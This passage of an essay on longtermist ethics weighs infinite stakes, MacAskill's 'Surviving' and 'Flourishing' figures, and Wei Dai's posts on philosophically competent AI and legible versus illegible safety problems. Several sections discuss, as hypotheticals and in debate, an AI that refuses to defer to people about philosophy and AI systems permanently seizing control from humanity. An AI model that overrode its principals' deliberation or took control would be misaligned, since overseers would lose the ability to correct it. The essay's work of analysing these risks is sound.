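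Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide the future's resources. The future would have about a tenth of its possible value if people who make valorium got a tenth of the galaxies, and twice that if they got a fifth. Giving better moral views slightly more influence when space settlement begins could therefore improve the future even if it doesn't prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether infinite stakes divide futures more sharply

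Exotic hypotheses support Dichotomy most clearly under the extended decision rule, which treats all purely good infinite futures alike. How resources are divided also matters less if Beckstead is right about infinite projects, since a group with a hundredth of the galaxies might achieve the same infinite value as a group that owned them all.

But the line between the clusters would then depend on whether a civilization creates infinite value. A civilization of happy, free people that lasted a trillion years without finding a way to do so would be on the nearly worthless side. Raising the chance of an acceptable outcome would mean raising the chance of creating infinite value, which may be very different from helping humanity survive.

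Futures can also be infinitely bad, so there is a third cluster. Suppose a policy raises the chance of an infinitely good future by 0.001 and the chance of an infinitely bad one by 0.002, and lowers the total chance of finite futures by 0.003. If only infinitely good futures are acceptable, someone who follows Maxipok will adopt the policy, because Maxipok counts finite and infinitely bad futures equally as failures. Under the extended decision rule, adopting it is a mistake.

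Other rules and hypotheses divide futures less sharply. Suppose one endless computer would give everyone on it a life worth 10 units, while another would give the same people lives worth 9. If we compare them person by person, the first is better by one unit for each of infinitely many people. The gap between two infinite futures can therefore be infinite, so improving the future may matter as much as surviving. Acausal influence also has no threshold between success and failure. If near-copies of us already repeat everything we do, our choices can make an infinite world somewhat better or worse. The value of an afterlife could also vary by degree, since people might be admitted one at a time.

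Uncertainty would usually blur the division too, since averaging a sharply divided set of futures with a more evenly spread one gives a set with plenty in the middle. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions that Dichotomy could still hold after this averaging if the best futures would be much better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. Exotic hypotheses can have this effect for a fanatic, because even a 1% credence in a sharply divided set of infinite futures would outweigh a 99% credence in finite futures of every quality. It would not outweigh them for someone who caps value.

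### Surviving and falling far short

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that making good futures better deserves roughly the same priority as avoiding catastrophe. He calls the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future "Surviving", and the average value of the future if we avoid one "Flourishing". He puts Surviving at about 80% and Flourishing at about 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

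On those figures, making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, a gain of 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise their value from 10% to 100%, and with an 80% chance of survival that is a gain of 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large as the first, and would be 9,801 times as large if Surviving were 99% and Flourishing 1%.

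These figures measure how much room there is for improvement, but a donor also needs to know how much improvement her money can buy. With MacAskill's numbers, one extra percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving, so Surviving is still the better purchase if a point of Flourishing costs more than eight times as much. MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving the future the strongest argument against his view, and he is not confident that Flourishing should come first.

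He also observes that a world on the brink of extinction is more likely than most to be badly coordinated or poorly directed, so if a donor rescues it, the future she saves may be worse than average. This lowers the value of preventing extinction, especially if the payoff requires unusual wisdom.

Exotic hypotheses could make the shortfall much worse. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If humanity's chance of obtaining an infinite payoff is clearly above 1 in 10,000, the best feasible future includes that payoff, and every finite future is worth a vanishing share of it. If the chance is lower, the payoff doesn't affect the benchmark, so the definition excludes very unlikely payoffs that a fanatic would still count, such as the positronium computers in Dyson's Wager.

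Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. Success is more likely if the island is large, the ship navigates well, or the crew can send out several boats. An infinite payoff might be a tiny island. Many boats could look for it if a small group could obtain it, but only one could if the whole civilization had to agree on the right theory of infinite ethics.

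MacAskill wants humanity to reach "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself toward near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be, instead of choosing an island now. He thinks viatopia would probably have very low existential risk, many moral outlooks, many possible futures still open, and careful reflection before major decisions. The convergence claim supports aiming for something similar, but Dai doubts that it is easy to build. He thinks it may take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, that shows people how to reflect on values and convinces everyone. He also worries that people adopt moral views partly to gain status and have good reason not to admit it.

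### Whether philosophy can wait until after advanced AI

In the comments on *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a critic responded to Dai's call for philosophically competent AI by saying that exotic stakes mostly seem to justify "the same short-term behavior". The critic argued that even someone who gives half her moral credence to a theory in which infinite universes matter overwhelmingly should first secure the resources of this universe. Her successors could then trade with agents elsewhere or look for ways to influence larger universes.

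The critic gave an economic argument for this. A person who wants to buy a house and one who wants to travel both have reason to earn money, and what either gains from an hour's work depends on the wage. Similarly, if distant civilizations can trade acausally, control of our galaxies is useful both to people who care about galaxies here and to people who care about universes elsewhere. Dai didn't accept trade as the starting point, because he thought it was not much more likely to work than the other ways of influencing larger universes.

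They also disagreed about how much larger universes should matter. Dai imagined learning that our universe could support either 10¹²⁰ computations or 10 to the power of 10¹²⁰. He thought more than 80% of the part of him that cares about wasted cosmic resources would consider the larger universe at least 100 times as valuable. The critic put the figure at 50% or 60%, and added that other universes seem much harder to influence except through trade, so their greater value might have little effect on what people should do here.

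The more important disagreement was about deference. The critic had in mind an AI that defers to people who are free to learn, deliberate, change themselves, and build a wiser AI and put it in charge. Dai feared that most people with a brilliant but deferential AI would never choose to do those things. They might settle for a level of philosophical understanding too low to benefit from larger universes, or their AIs might help them find experiences and arguments that distort their values beyond repair.

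The critic asked why an AI that refused to defer about philosophy would be better than one that refused to defer about how people should deliberate. Dai answered that how to deliberate is itself a hard philosophical problem. The critic then asked Dai to explain clearly why the problem mattered so much, ideally with numbers. Dai promised to think about it.

The critic is right that exotic stakes barely change the case for survival. But agreeing that survival matters doesn't settle how to build AI, and that choice may come long before anyone knows much about larger universes. It could resemble the choice between freedom and strict control, because a cautious, obedient AI might make survival more likely but make the survivors less likely to become wise.

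*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent-aligned AI?* supports the critic. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its users want. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. If the AI is at least as good at metaethics as today's philosophers, people can ask it to do all the work philosophers would otherwise do now. This works only if the AI is good enough at philosophy, people ask it, they take its answers seriously, and all this happens before they make any irreversible choices. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 41%.

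In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer tells a parable about humans who devote themselves to helping ants but use their greater abilities only for immediate tasks. They develop no theory of infectious disease, and colonies collapse while the humans go on doing their tasks well. An AI could fail its users in the same way if it answered every question but never told them which questions they had missed.

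But Dai's preferred solution may not be available. A commenter on his *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* points out that philosophy depends on abilities such as reasoning precisely and noticing confusion, which are central to intelligence in general. It may therefore be impossible to make an AI better at philosophy without also making it more powerful.

### Dai's position in November 2025

Dai returned to the subject in three posts. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (4 November 2025), he calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and governments can easily understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well release one despite problems too obscure for them to recognize. Solving legible problems can therefore do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the others.

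Suppose safety work on visible problems raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.90, but the earlier release lowers the chance that survivors are wise from 0.25 to 0.20. The chance that humanity both survives and is wise then falls from 0.20 to 0.18, so the safety work has made things worse for people who need wise successors.

One commenter doubted that leaders would stop for problems they can see. The commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". If visible problems don't delay anyone, then solving them is useful and doesn't speed anyone up. Dai mentions another reply, which he attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that people may need to solve easier, more visible problems before they can learn to solve the obscure ones.

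On 9 November, Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to explain. It includes the possibility of influencing vastly larger universes, and the need for philosophically competent AI to avoid catastrophic errors after AI matches human abilities. He feels somewhat hopeless about getting the right people to understand them all, though future AI advisers might help. He suggests it may be more useful to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see.

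In a separate entry in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says some AI risks other than takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades. One example is the risk of mistreating AI systems, since treating them well may depend on understanding consciousness.

A long pause would bring wisdom and survival into conflict, because humanity would face its other dangers while it waited. At a risk of 20% per century, 30 years of waiting carries about a 6.5% chance of existential catastrophe. The wait would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance that survivors are wise from 20% to at least 21.4%. The 6.5% figure is too high, because any such estimate includes risk from AI, which the pause would reduce. But on this account, the pause would gain nothing unless people used the extra decades to make progress in philosophy.

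### AI outcomes that people could not undo

If AI systems seized control permanently, humanity could no longer correct anything they did later. Whether the vast payoff would also be lost depends on the systems' goals. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that the replacement of humanity by AI would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not necessarily an astronomical one, because it need not eliminate the vast number of future lives. On an exotic hypothesis, AI successors might run endless computers full of happy minds. They might also run none, or fill them with misery. Nobody could reverse the takeover after finding out which, so it makes sense to treat it as unrecoverable even if some AI futures would be valuable.

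People could also lose the payoff while remaining in charge. A company or government with a powerful AI might make its own values permanent, or a treaty might fix the legal status of digital minds before anyone knows whether they can suffer. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists other arrangements that people might lock in after human-level AI arrives, including a permanent world government, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space. Locking in poor values is an existential catastrophe when it permanently rules out most of the value the future could have had. Losing 5% of that value forever would not qualify, and some lock-in might be excellent, such as a permanent ban on torturing digital minds.

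Ordinary legal tools can keep some of these decisions open. The article suggests that major treaties on digital rights and space should expire unless governments renew them, and that governments could temporarily ban settling space or acquiring resources there. It also recommends sharing power within the institutions that will govern AI, to prevent one company or country from locking in the rules alone. These measures may make survival less likely. If a single authority could more reliably prevent a war or a dangerous release of AI, dividing its power would again mean choosing between a safer world and one more likely to become wise.

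Losing the ability to correct philosophical mistakes is harder to notice, because it can happen without a hostile AI or a tyrant. People might own everything and mean well, yet have AI advisers that repeat their errors back to them. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines decision-makers who expect moral arguments to change their minds, so they irrevocably commit their resources beforehand or arrange never to hear the arguments. A mistake about infinite ethics could make a civilization lose most of the value it might have created, even if its citizens never went hungry or saw anything go wrong.

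A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* thinks most philosophical problems can wait if AI is corrigible, meaning people can still correct it, but concedes that the public might use that power to replace right answers with wrong ones. As a partial remedy, the commenter suggests setting up 20 separate groups of philosophers, choosing one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after 30 years. Another participant replied that whoever controls a corrigible AI then needs correcting. Corrigibility is valuable because it keeps mistakes reversible for a time, but someone must still recognize the mistake and have enough influence to get it fixed.

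Dai's third post, *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (12 November 2025), borrows a rule from cryptography. Anyone may invent a new cipher, but nobody should rely on it until experts have reviewed it extensively and agree that it is probably secure. He wants the same restraint from people who would build highly consequential systems on their own theories of what morality is. Experts in cryptography can prove a design insecure by breaking it. Dai recalls a boss who set out to discredit a random number generator by finding a way to predict its output from its past output. Nobody knows how to run a comparable attack on a theory of value, so a civilization could build on a false one for a billion years without any test showing the error.
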